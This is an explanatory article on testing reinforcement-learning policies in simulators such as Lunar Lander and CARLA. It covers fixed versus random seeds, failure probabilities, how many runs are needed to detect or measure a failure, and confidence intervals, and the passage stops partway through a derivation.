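# Deterministic and Stochastic Test Runs in the Search for Failures of Learned Policies

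## How is a learned policy tested, and where does randomness enter?

Policy testing means running a learned controller, called a policy, in chosen situations to find the ones in which it fails. The tests are usually run in a simulator. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. Developers usually train a neural network to do this by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions and receives numerical rewards and penalties, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that it collects more reward. Such policies steer simulated cars and spacecraft and control robots that walk over rough ground. The networks are too opaque to check by reading, and there are too many situations a policy could face to test them all, so testers have to choose which ones to run.

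Most of these simulations involve chance, so the tester must choose between deterministic and stochastic execution. In deterministic execution, the tester fixes every random draw, so that repeating a test should give the same result, and runs each test once. In stochastic execution, the draws vary between runs, and the tester runs each test several times. The choice affects which failures the tester finds and how many. Fixing the draws is the usual practice. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, describes deterministic test cases as the kind "considered by most of the literature".

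### A lander as an example

Lunar Lander is a small simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. It belongs to Gymnasium, an open-source library of reinforcement learning environments, and its rules are on the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page. The craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push. At every time step, the policy receives eight numbers: the craft's position and velocity (two numbers each), its angle, its rate of turn, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The policy then picks one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing. The simulator computes the craft's next position, and the cycle repeats until the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest.

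This is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Strictly, the lander's eight numbers leave out part of the state, such as the shape of the hills, so the policy acts on an observation of the state. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe the library's two main operations in these terms. `reset` samples a starting state and returns an observation of it, and `step` takes an action, samples the next state from T, and returns the new observation and the reward.

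A test input is whatever the tester sets before the run starts. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by the same group, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) use two numbers between −1000 and 1000 as the test input for Lunar Lander, which give the initial push. They also tested a policy for Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot that crosses an obstacle course, with a list of 15 codes as the test input, each standing for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump.

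A run is one execution of a test input from start to finish. It produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The oracle is the rule that classifies a trajectory as a pass or a failure. Mazouni and colleagues count a lander run as a failure if the craft crashes into the ground or leaves the screen, and a walker run as a failure if the robot's body touches the ground. The oracle is separate from the reward. The lander loses 100 points for crashing and gains 100 for landing safely, but according to the documentation, a run is a solution only if it scores at least 200 points. A craft can therefore land safely and pass the oracle but score below 200.

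### Where chance enters, and what a seed controls

Some of the randomness enters before the policy acts. In *lunar_lander.py*, the simulation's source code in Gym (Gymnasium's predecessor), each reset draws twelve random terrain heights, flattens the middle five to make the landing pad, and then draws the two components of the starting push.

More randomness enters during flight, in the environment's response to each action. At every step the code draws two small random numbers, which shift the position and direction of an engine's thrust if it fires, so the same action in the same state can have different effects. An optional wind adds to this variation. Other environments add randomness in other ways. In the later version of the Arcade Learning Environment, a test bed of Atari games, the environment repeats the policy's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the newly chosen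 one (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018, *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

The policy can also introduce randomness. If π spreads its probability over several actions, the program has to draw one of them at each step. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a tester can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely action. But if the deployed system will sample its actions, the tester has examined a slightly different policy.

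Finally, randomness can enter through the simulator's timing and arithmetic. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that in the IsaacGym simulator, which runs thousands of environments at once on a graphics processor, the scheduling of work can change the order of operations, and the tiny differences then grow until the runs diverge.

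A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. It controls only what the program draws from that generator. In Gymnasium, the seed passed to `reset` starts the environment's generator, which determines the starting state and the engine noise. Random sampling from the set of actions needs its own seed, according to the Farama Foundation's *Env* page, and a policy network that samples its actions normally uses the generator of its machine-learning library. Rounding and scheduling do not use a generator, so a seed cannot control them. Nagarajan and colleagues made the training of a game-playing policy repeatable by giving each random part of the process its own seeded generator and switching the graphics processor to deterministic arithmetic, but the same program still produced different learning curves on two machines.

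For years, two flaws in Lunar Lander could make runs with the same seed differ. In the older code, a second random number generator set the wind's starting point when the program created the environment, so the seed passed to `reset` did not affect it. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* for October 2024 also report that a reset did not completely destroy the previous simulated world, which in particular cases made the environment non-deterministic. `LunarLander-v3` fixed that bug and redraws the wind at each reset. A seed is therefore an incomplete record without the environment's version number, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends saving both with every run, along with the configuration and the exact version of the code.

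Calling `reset` without a seed does not restart the random number generator. The documentation advises users to pass a seed only once, just after creating the environment, which suits training because each episode should differ. A tester who wants to repeat a particular run has to pass the seed every time. Lunar Lander's terrain, push and engine noise all come in sequence from one generator, so a new seed changes all three. To keep the terrain fixed while the noise varies, the tester must reseed the generator after the reset or edit the simulation.

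### The failure probability

Write ω for all the random draws in a run taken together, and f(x, ω) for the verdict on test input x under those draws: 1 for a failure, 0 for a pass. The failure probability of x is

p(x) = Pr[ f(x, ω) = 1 ],

the long-run share of runs of x that fail when the draws are fresh each time. It follows from the decision process and the policy. If x fixes the starting state s₀, a run that goes through a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on has probability

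π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

and p(x) is the sum of these products over every trajectory that the oracle counts as a failure. The policy's own sampling enters through the π factors and the environment's randomness through the T factors. If both are deterministic, only one trajectory is possible and p(x) is either 0 or 1.

A deterministic execution fixes ω at one value, so its verdict is a single draw in which failure has probability p(x). If, for example, a certain push makes the lander crash in one run out of five, a tester who picks a seed blindly has an 80 per cent chance of picking one under which it lands safely. Every repetition with that seed will then pass. Nagarajan and colleagues point out the same effect in a deterministic Atari game, where 100 repetitions of a policy that always takes its top-rated action give 100 identical trajectories. A pass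 under one seed shows only that p(x) is below 1, and a failure shows only that it is above 0.

Mazouni and colleagues fixed the random effects in their experiments, and they acknowledge that this limited them to a subset of the faults that testing could detect.

The tester partly decides what counts as x and what counts as ω. Betten and colleagues define a test case as a starting state together with the key that determines all the pseudorandom draws in the environment. If the policy is also made deterministic, nothing varies between runs of the same test case, so it either always fails or never does. If the tester leaves the key out, p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Similarly, p(x) for the lander averages over engine noise alone if the terrain is part of the test input, but over both engine noise and terrain if the terrain varies from run to run, and the two values may be very different.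 A failure probability is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states what could vary between runs.

### How a search for failures works

Because good policies fail rarely, testers have to search for failures. The tester runs the policy on some initial test inputs, often random ones, and scores each run. The search program then keeps the promising inputs, runs slightly altered copies of them (mutations), and repeats this until the testing budget runs out. A mutation slightly changes the lander's initial push or changes at least one of the walker's obstacles. A pass/fail verdict alone makes a poor score because it doesn't show how close a passing run came to failing. Mazouni and colleagues therefore used the policy's total reward as the score in two of the searches they compared, and looked for inputs that lower it. Quality-diversity search, which they introduced to policy testing,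 follows the same loop but keeps the best example found of each distinct kind of behaviour.

The baseline for any such method is random testing, which draws each input without using the results of earlier runs. It can outperform guided methods. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave random testing and five guided methods 12 hours each on the same tasks. On Bipedal Walker, random testing found about 8,000 distinct crashes on average, second to MDPFuzz, a mutation-based method that found about 11,900. Speed explains much of this result. Random testing completed about 445,000 tests in the 12 hours, while the slowest guided method completed about 7,400 and found 97 crashes. Guidance mattered more in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator where every method completed only around 2,000 tests, and three of the five guided methods beat random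 testing there.

The word "seed" has two meanings in this literature. In fuzzing, the branch of software testing that feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs, an "initial seed" is a starting input for the search to mutate. Kang and colleagues use the word this way, but in the same paper they also report repeating their experiments with distinct random seeds, the numbers used to initialize a random number generator.

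### Three meanings of "number of runs"

In a paper, "100 runs" can mean three things. It can mean 100 runs of one test input, which give an estimate of p(x) for that input. It can mean one run of each of 100 different test inputs, which covers more situations but yields only a single draw from each. Or it can mean 100 repetitions of a whole campaign (one complete search for failures), done to compare search methods, because a search that starts from random inputs can do well or badly by chance.

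In their main experiments, Mazouni and colleagues ran each test input once and reported the median of ten campaigns for each method. Each campaign had 5,000 tests, for a total of 50,000 runs per method in each environment. The ten campaigns show how much a search method's results vary, and those of Novelty Search varied a good deal. They don't show how often any particular push makes the lander crash.

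Nagarajan and colleagues scored every trained policy over 100 episodes, but what those episodes tested depended on the version of the game. In the deterministic version, they began each episode from a different starting state, since repeating one start would have been pointless. This gave them 100 test inputs with one run each. In the version with randomly repeated actions, they used a single starting state and gave each episode a different seed for the repetitions, which gave them one test input with 100 runs.

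### Failing inputs and faults

A failing input is a test input that a study counts as having revealed a failure, and a fault is the wrong decision or defect in the policy behind that failure. Papers often use one word for both, and Mazouni and colleagues explicitly call their failure-triggering inputs "faults for short". The number of failing inputs and the number of faults can differ greatly. When Kang and colleagues grouped the walker's crashes by the similarity of their trajectories, MDPFuzz's roughly 11,900 crashes formed 13 clusters on average, while random testing's 8,000 formed about 16. In the examples they examined closely, the robot in one cluster moved slowly on unstable footing and fell forwards, and in another it lost its posture and fell backwards. A cluster is only a proxy for a fault, but it is probably a closer one than a single crash.

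Conversely, two nearly identical failing inputs can result from two different faults. Kang and colleagues give the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different starting positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly.

Some failing inputs do not reveal a fault in the policy. If no sequence of actions could have avoided the crash, the test is unsolvable and, as Betten and colleagues note, gives no information about the quality of the policy. They therefore keep only test cases that at least one of a set of policies has passed. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if a separately trained policy completes the same task. This check is conservative because it also discards real faults that the two policies share, and the separately trained policy they used in CARLA failed 2.5 per cent of random tests.

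## Why can a policy pass a fixed test and still fail when the run is random?

A fixed test shows only one of the many runs that a policy could produce from the same input. If that run is safe, the policy passes every time the tester repeats the test, and the unsafe runs never appear. Some fixed tests also remove the policy's random choices, so the run may be one that the deployed policy would hardly ever produce.

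### How published methods handle randomness

Learned policies are hard to test partly because both the policies and their environments can behave randomly, as Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) note in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. Many testing methods remove this randomness, though not always for the same reason.

Mazouni and colleagues needed each test input to have a single behaviour because quality-diversity search groups inputs by the behaviour they produce, and an input with several possible trajectories could belong in several groups. Fixing the random effects gives each input one trajectory, one behaviour and one pass-or-fail result. They require only that the tester can set the simulator's starting state and random seed.

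Betten and colleagues rate the difficulty of a test case by the share of a group of policies that fail it. If the random draws could vary, a test case might look difficult only because several of the policies had bad luck. To rule this out and get "a more controlled analysis", they include the random key in the test case and have every policy take its most likely action.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, go further and execute all their test inputs under one fixed seed, to minimise the effect of chance on the results. Their method first tries the inputs that look hardest, such as the strongest pushes on the lander, and spreads the rest evenly over the input space. They generate the inputs with different seeds and repeat each search 20 times, but these repetitions vary only the choice of inputs.

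The verdicts in *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) depend on the assumption that runs are deterministic. The paper's method, Delta, looks for runs in which a policy did worse than it could have. It trains a second policy, the challenger, on records of the first policy's tests and starts both from the same state. If the challenger collects more reward, Delta reports a defect. In the experiments, any margin counted, and Delta reported an average of 2,518 defects per environment. This rule would not work in a noisy environment without adjustment, because two identical copies of a policy would score differently from run to run, and each would beat the other about half the time.

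Other papers run each input once without stating whether they fixed the random draws. In *MDPFuzz* (2021), Pang, Yuan and Wang mutate only the starting state, run the policy from it, and record any crash the oracle reports. Running each input once saves time, but unless the tester also sets a seed, the verdict still depends on chance and the tester may be unable to reproduce a crash.

Kang and colleagues repeated each campaign five times with distinct seeds, but they don't say whether they fixed the random draws within individual runs. They treat two crashes as distinct if either the starting input or the trajectory differs, so if the draws vary, one input can crash along two trajectories and count twice. The missing detail also makes the differences between campaigns harder to explain. MDPFuzz's crash count in CARLA had a standard deviation of 55 per cent of its mean across the five campaigns,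 and some of that spread may come from the search and some from chance events on the road.

Tests often combine a fixed seed with a policy that always takes its most likely action. For example, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, gives each task a fixed seed and has its open-weight models always choose their top-rated output. But the two measures affect a test differently.

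### Fixing the seed and taking the most likely action

Fixing the seed does not change the policy. At each step the program still draws an action from π(a | s), but the draws are the same on every repetition. The deployed policy could produce the same run, so any failure in it is real. If the tester ran the same input under many randomly chosen seeds, the share of failures would approach p(x).

Taking the most likely action replaces π with another policy:

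π̂(s) = the action a for which π(a | s) is largest.

The policy π̂ has its own failure probability, p̂(x), which may be lower or higher than p(x). Running π̂ under more seeds gives a better estimate of p̂(x), but not of p(x).

Suppose, as an illustration, that a run lasts 20 steps. At each step the policy picks a safe action with probability 0.99 and a fatal one with probability 0.01, and the environment adds no randomness. The most likely action is always safe, so π̂ never fails. A sampled run survives only if all 20 draws come out safe, so

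p(x) = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The sampled policy therefore crashes in 18 per cent of runs, while its deterministic version never crashes. A tester who keeps the sampled policy but fixes the seed has an 18 per cent chance of choosing a seed that leads to a crash. With any other seed, the policy passes every time the test is repeated.

The gap between deterministic and sampled runs grows with the length of the run. At the same risk per step, sampled runs fail 63 per cent of the time over 100 steps and more than 99.99 per cent of the time over 1,000 steps, the length of a full run in the humanoid-robot tests of Lin and colleagues. The deterministic run still never fails, but it is very unusual, since only about 4 in 100,000 sampled runs of 1,000 steps would take the most likely action at every step.

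The example assumes that every mistake is fatal and that the risk is the same at each step. Real policies can often recover from a bad action on the next step, so their risk may build up much more slowly.

With continuous actions, such as the torques at a robot's joints, the network usually outputs the centre and width of a bell curve. The deterministic test uses the centre as the action. A sampled action almost never falls exactly there, so every sampled run includes some jitter that the deterministic test leaves out. A walking robot may tolerate this jitter on flat ground but fall because of it at the edge of a pit.

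Always taking the most likely action can also make a policy look worse than it is. Suppose that in one state a policy gives a fatal action probability 0.4 and each of three safe actions probability 0.2. π̂ crashes every time it reaches that state because the fatal action is the most likely one, while the sampled policy survives 60 per cent of the time.

A policy can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two positions, A and B, each of which has an exit. At either position, the policy moves to the other with probability 0.9 and takes the exit with probability 0.1. If the oracle has a 50-step time limit, the deterministic version always fails because it moves between A and B for ever. The sampled policy has a 10 per cent chance of leaving at each step, so it fails in only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, of runs.

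Whether the tester notices such a loop depends on the oracle. In the CARLA tests of Kang and colleagues, a car fails if it collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps, so a car that circled endlessly would fail. It would pass if the oracle checked only for collisions.

The tester should therefore run the policy the way its developers will deploy it. Mazouni and colleagues describe deterministic execution as common in both testing and deployment, and if the deployed system always takes the most likely action, π̂ is the right policy to test. The environment may still behave randomly, though, and a test that fixes its seed covers only one of the possible outcomes.

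### One seed for a whole campaign

Giving every input the same seed can also make the measured failure rate wrong, even when many inputs are tested. Suppose a tester picks n test inputs at random and runs each once under the same draws ω. Let g(ω) be the share of all possible inputs that fail under ω, and let P be the average of p(x) over all inputs. As n grows, the share of failures in the campaign approaches g(ω), which is above P for some seeds and below it for others. The average of g(ω) over all seeds is exactly P.

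Testing with a fixed seed can mislead the tester about individual inputs. Suppose 1,000 inputs each have a failure probability of 0.2. On average over seeds, 200 of them fail and 800 pass. The 200 look dangerous and the 800 look safe, even though all 1,000 are equally risky. A different seed would produce a different set of failures.

The estimate of P also contains an error that more inputs can't remove. If every input shares one seed, the variance of the estimate is

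Var[g(ω)] + E[g(ω)(1 − g(ω))] / n,

where Var and E are the variance and the average over seeds. If each input gets its own fresh seed, the variance is

P(1 − P) / n.

As n grows, the second expression goes to zero, but the first never falls below Var[g(ω)], because every verdict in the campaign depends on the same draws.

For example, suppose one seed in ten gives the lander difficult terrain, where 30 per cent of pushes end in a crash, and the other nine give it easy terrain, where 1 per cent do. The true average crash rate is 3.9 per cent. Nine times out of ten, a campaign of 10,000 pushes under one seed will give an estimate of about 1 per cent, with an apparent margin of error of a few tenths of a percentage point. A million pushes under that seed would give the same wrong answer with a smaller apparent margin. If each of the 10,000 pushes had its own seed, the estimate would usually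 fall within about 0.4 points of 3.9 per cent.

The more strongly the seed affects all the inputs in the same way, the larger this shared error is. In Lunar Lander, the same terrain can help or hurt many landings at once. The engine noise probably has less of a shared effect, since the same sequence of nudges reaches each craft in a different position. Some environments have no such error. In Gymnasium's Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, where it drives a weak car out of a valley, the equations of motion contain no noise, so the seed has no effect once the tester has set the starting state and made the policy deterministic.

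Lin and colleagues tested all three of these environments, as well as the humanoid robot. In 100,000 random tests, their lander policy failed 164 times. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent margin of about 25 either way, but this accounts only for the random choice of pushes, not for how the count would change on other terrain. Their method needed 70 tests on average to find the lander's first failure, compared with 533 for random testing. It would probably still need fewer tests with a different seed, because the strongest pushes should be difficult on most terrain, but the size of the advantage might change.

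A shared seed also limits which failing inputs a search can find, as Mazouni and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiments. The search can find only inputs that fail under the chosen seed ω, those with f(x, ω) = 1. It misses inputs that have p(x) > 0 but fail only under other seeds, and running it longer with the same seed doesn't change this.

A fixed seed can hide some failing inputs without hiding the fault that causes them. If a policy handles sideways drift badly, a push that passes under one seed may be close to another push that fails under that seed and reveals the fault. But a fault that appears only on steep ground will stay hidden if the seed produces gentle hills. A fixed terrain can also make one kind of failure unusually common. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that in many of the lander failures found by quality-diversity search, the craft touched down in various places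 but later hit the same edge of the landscape.

In ordinary software testing, a fixed seed can hide many failures. Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022), in *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, examined 114 machine-learning projects and identified 461 tests that fail without their seeds. They call seed-setting a "workaround" that makes tests brittle and can cause developers to miss bugs that only another sequence of computations would trigger. Lightrun reposted an issue report from Cirq, a software library for quantum computing, about three tests that never failed in 500 runs each with their seeds in place. Without the seeds, they failed in about 24, 30 and 32 per cent of runs.

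These tests checked program code, not learned policies, and some of the failures may come from the tests themselves. A test that requires a random algorithm to reach 90 per cent accuracy will sometimes fail even if the code is correct. For 42 of the tests, Dutta and colleagues tried other fixes, such as changing the algorithm's settings or the test's limits, and developers had accepted 19 of these when the paper appeared. The results show that a fixed seed can make an unreliable test always pass, but not how often it hides a real defect.

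### The case for deterministic tests

Deterministic tests let the tester replay a failure exactly. If a simulated car crashes at step 140, the developer can run the test again, stop at step 130 and inspect what the policy observed. If the random draws change between runs, the car may not crash the second time. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the main trade-off is that deterministic environments are easy to debug and reproduce but may not reflect real-world variability.

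A simulator needs careful design to replay a run exactly. *NetForge RL* (2026) describes a simulator for training policies to defend computer networks, in which a given seed reproduces every observation and reward bit for bit. Each episode has its own random generator, and a reset reseeds every component that carries information from one step to the next. The timestamps in the simulated logs also start from a seeded value, because reading the computer's clock would make every run different. Any change to the code must pass a suite of 342 tests, which includes comparing new runs with a stored fingerprint of a reference trajectory and checking that two environments running side by side in one program do not affect each other.

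A tester can draw a new seed for each run, save it, and still replay any failed run exactly. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists controlling, replaying and logging the random elements as ways to reproduce a failure, though it finds that current testing frameworks for language-model agents offer little support for this.

Deterministic tests are also useful for regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose an input has a failure probability of 0.2 both before and after a change. If the tester runs it once before and once after, with new random draws each time, the two verdicts will differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. Across 1,000 such inputs, about 320 verdicts would change even though the policy was no better or worse, whereas none would change if the draws were fixed and the policy was unchanged.

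Shared draws can make a comparison between two policies more precise for the same reason. If A and B are their scores on the same test input, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If two policies face the same terrain and noise, a difficult draw tends to lower both scores. Their scores then have positive covariance, so the difference between them varies less. Statisticians call this use of shared draws common random numbers. It suits Lunar Lander because the simulator draws two noise values at every step whether or not an engine fires, so both policies get the same noise at the same step. The comparison still needs many seeds, since one policy may be better on one terrain and worse on another.

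Fixing the noise helps less once the new policy behaves differently. A small change in an early action can put the lander somewhere else a second later, so the same noise acts on a different situation. A fixed test can therefore change from pass to fail even though the probability of failure, p(x), has stayed the same or fallen. Changes to the simulator can have a similar effect. If a programmer adds one random draw near the start of a run, every later draw from that generator shifts by one place, and the stored trajectories no longer match. The mismatch is useful if nothing was supposed to change, but otherwise it is a false alarm.

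The other main advantage is coverage. With a budget of 5,000 runs, a tester can try 5,000 inputs once each or 500 inputs ten times each. If failures are confined to a small part of the input space, the first plan is more likely to reach it. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), also by Mazouni's group, mapped a lander policy's failures by testing 4 million evenly spread pushes, one for each unit square of the input space. Ten runs per push would have required 40 million runs. In CARLA, Kang and colleagues could run only about 2,000 tests per method in 12 hours. At ten runs per input, they could have tried only about 200 inputs in a space with 66 dimensions.

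Giving each input its own recorded seed takes no more computing time than using one seed for all of them, so a campaign can cover just as many inputs. Each run can still be replayed exactly, and the runs no longer share the error that comes from using a single seed. The test cases of Betten and colleagues allow this, since each contains its own key. However, when a search compares two neighbouring inputs, a worse score could then come from either the input or its seed.

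## How many runs does it take to see a failure, and how many to measure its rate?

When the random draws vary, one run is not enough to judge a test input, so the tester has to decide how many to do. Seeing a failure takes far fewer runs than measuring how often it happens. If an input fails once in a thousand runs on average, about 3,000 runs will usually produce a failure, but estimating the rate to within roughly 10 per cent takes about 100,000. These figures assume that every run uses fresh random draws, so the runs are independent and have the same failure probability p.

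### The chance of seeing a failure

One run passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95 per cent, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

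| Failure probability p | Chance of a failure in 10 runs | Chance of a failure in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If an input fails with probability p on each run, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average, but it often takes longer. An input that fails in 1 per cent of runs has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 times in a row.

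The 95 per cent chance applies to each input separately. If a tester runs 1,000 inputs 299 times each, and each input fails in 1 per cent of runs, about 50 of them will show no failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing all 1,000 fail at least once, the tester needs 983 runs of each. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, discussed below with sequential tests, makes the same kind of correction.

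### What a clean record shows

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after n runs without a failure. The limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 3 per cent after 100 clean runs and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. After ten, it is 26 per cent, slightly below the rule's 30 per cent. A single clean run rules out very little, because the limit is still 95 per cent.

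The chance that p lies below 3/n also depends on how common risky inputs were before testing, so the limit does not imply that this chance is 95 per cent. If nearly all the inputs in a campaign fail in 1 per cent of runs, most of those with 299 clean runs will be risky inputs that passed by chance.

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) implements the detection formula as a plug-in for pytest, a Python testing tool. The tester writes an ordinary test and supplies the failure probability p that the test should be able to detect and the acceptable chance ε of missing it. From these, the plug-in calculates the maximum number of runs, k. It stops and reports a failure as soon as one run fails, and reports a pass if all k runs pass.

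The paper derives k from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every coupon in a set at least once. Here the set has two coupons, "pass" and "fail", and the chance that k runs leave one of them unseen is

(1 − p)ᵏ + pᵏ.

The plug-in picks the smallest k that brings this below ε. The term pᵏ is the chance that every run fails, which is negligible when p is small, so k is almost equal to n in the detection formula. With ε = 0.05, k is 299 for p = 0.01 and 2,995 for p = 0.001.

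Christensen and colleagues tried the plug-in on policies for two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice dotted with holes and moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. It was allowed to fall into a hole in at most 1 per cent of runs and to exceed the step limit in at most 0.1 per cent. In Cliff Walking, the agent has to keep away from an edge, and it was allowed to fall off within 30 steps in at most 0.1 per cent of runs.

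Each policy was also run 100,000 times to estimate the true failure rates. The policies exceeded the step limit in 0.2 per cent of runs on a small lake and 6 per cent on a larger one, and fell off the cliff in 0.7 per cent of runs. Each test was repeated 100 times, and ProbTest detected the 0.2 per cent failure in 99 repetitions and the other two failures in all 100. The estimated rate of falls into holes was zero to three decimal places, and ProbTest never reported such a fall.

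These results cover policies that either clearly broke a requirement or almost never failed. The method is less suitable for a policy that fails occasionally but within the permitted rate, because it reports a violation after a single failure. For example, if the limit is 1 per cent and a policy fails in 0.2 per cent of runs, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one of 299 runs fails and the test rejects the policy, even though its failure rate is a fifth of the limit.

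A tester who overestimates the failure probability p will plan too few runs. If the tester plans for a p of 1 per cent and the real value is 0.5 per cent, 299 runs find a failure only 78 per cent of the time. Christensen and colleagues therefore advise testers who are unsure of p to choose a smaller ε, which adds runs.

### How the verdict rule changes the count

ProbTest counts a test input as failing if any of its runs fails. Other verdict rules can give very different counts on the same policy. For example, suppose there are 1,000 test inputs, of which 20 always fail, 80 fail with probability 0.3 and 900 fail with probability 0.01. The table shows how many inputs a tester should expect to count as failing.

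| Runs per input | Any run failed | At least 20% of runs failed | Most runs failed | Every run failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 5 | 131 | 131 | 33 | 20 |
| 10 | 184 | 92 | 24 | 20 |
| 100 | 671 | 99 | 20 | 20 |

With one run per input, all the rules give the same expected count of 53 failing inputs, made up of the 20 that always fail, 24 of the 80 and 9 of the 900. With five runs, an input with p = 0.3 has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, chance of failing at least once, but only a 16 per cent chance of failing at least three times. Going from one run to five therefore raises the "any" count and lowers the "most" count.

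As the number of runs grows, the share of an input's runs that fail settles near p(x), so a rule with a fixed threshold eventually counts the inputs whose failure probability is above that threshold. In the example, 100 inputs have a failure probability above 20 per cent and 20 have one above 50 per cent. The "any" rule's threshold falls as n increases, because one failure is 10 per cent of ten runs but 1 per cent of a hundred. The rule therefore counts inputs that fail more and more rarely. At 100 runs, 571 of the 671 inputs it counts fail on average once in a hundred runs, and with enough runs the count reaches 1,000.

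A count of failing inputs therefore means little unless the tester also gives the number of runs and the verdict rule. Reports of 53 and 671 failing inputs could describe the same policy tested on the same inputs. The share of individual runs that fail is more stable, because its expected value, 5.3 per cent in this example, does not depend on how many runs each input gets.

The list of failing inputs is also less stable than the count. If a tester ran all 1,000 inputs twice, with new random draws the second time, about 53 would fail in each pass, but only about 27 would fail in both.

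Which rule to use depends on the harm. "Any run failed" makes sense for a collision that should never happen. "Most runs failed" finds inputs that the policy generally cannot handle, but it misses nearly all of the 80 inputs on which the policy crashes in three runs out of ten. Publishing the number of failed runs for each input lets readers apply the rule they prefer. All these counts assume that the tester can add runs without testing fewer inputs, which would not be possible with a fixed budget.

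### Measuring a failure rate

If k of n runs fail, the natural estimate of p is p̂ = k/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For an input that fails in 20 per cent of runs, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 13 percentage points after 10 runs, 4 points after 100 and 1.3 points after 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

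A confidence interval turns the estimate into a range. The textbook normal interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p̂, using p̂ in place of the unknown p to calculate the standard error. It works badly when there are few runs or few failures. With two failures in ten runs, it stretches from −5 to 45 per cent. With no failures, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that p is certain to be 0. If the true failure probability is 1 per cent, a set of 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures. The interval then misses the true value, so a nominal 95 per cent interval contains it only about 63 per cent of the time.

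The Wilson interval avoids this collapse. It contains every value of p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that p instead of from p̂. For two failures in ten runs, the interval is 6 to 51 per cent. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes any p that would produce at least as many failures as were observed, or at most as many, less than 2.5 per cent of the time. For the same example, it is 3 to 56 per cent.

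In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the exact interval because it reaches the stated confidence for every value of p. The Wilson interval reaches it only on average over p and can fall short for particular values. The difference is small for most test reports, but it matters more when a safety claim depends on the exact confidence level.

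To choose the number of runs in advance, a tester can use the Hoeffding bound. For an estimate that lies within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95 per cent confidence, the Hoeffding bound gives 185 runs for a margin of 0.1, 738 for 0.05 and 18,445 for 0.01. It holds for every p but gives more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues calculate that the exact interval needs 9,701 runs for a margin of 0.01 in the worst case, when p is one half. Christensen and colleagues compare ProbTest with the Hoeffding bound at this margin and say the bound requires more than 70,000 runs, but the formula gives 18,445, which is still about six times the 2,995 runs of their longest tests.

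A margin of 0.01 is of little use for a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, since the estimate could be ten times too high. Here the error relative to p matters more. Dividing the standard error by p gives

√( (1 − p) / (np) ) ≈ 1 / √(np),

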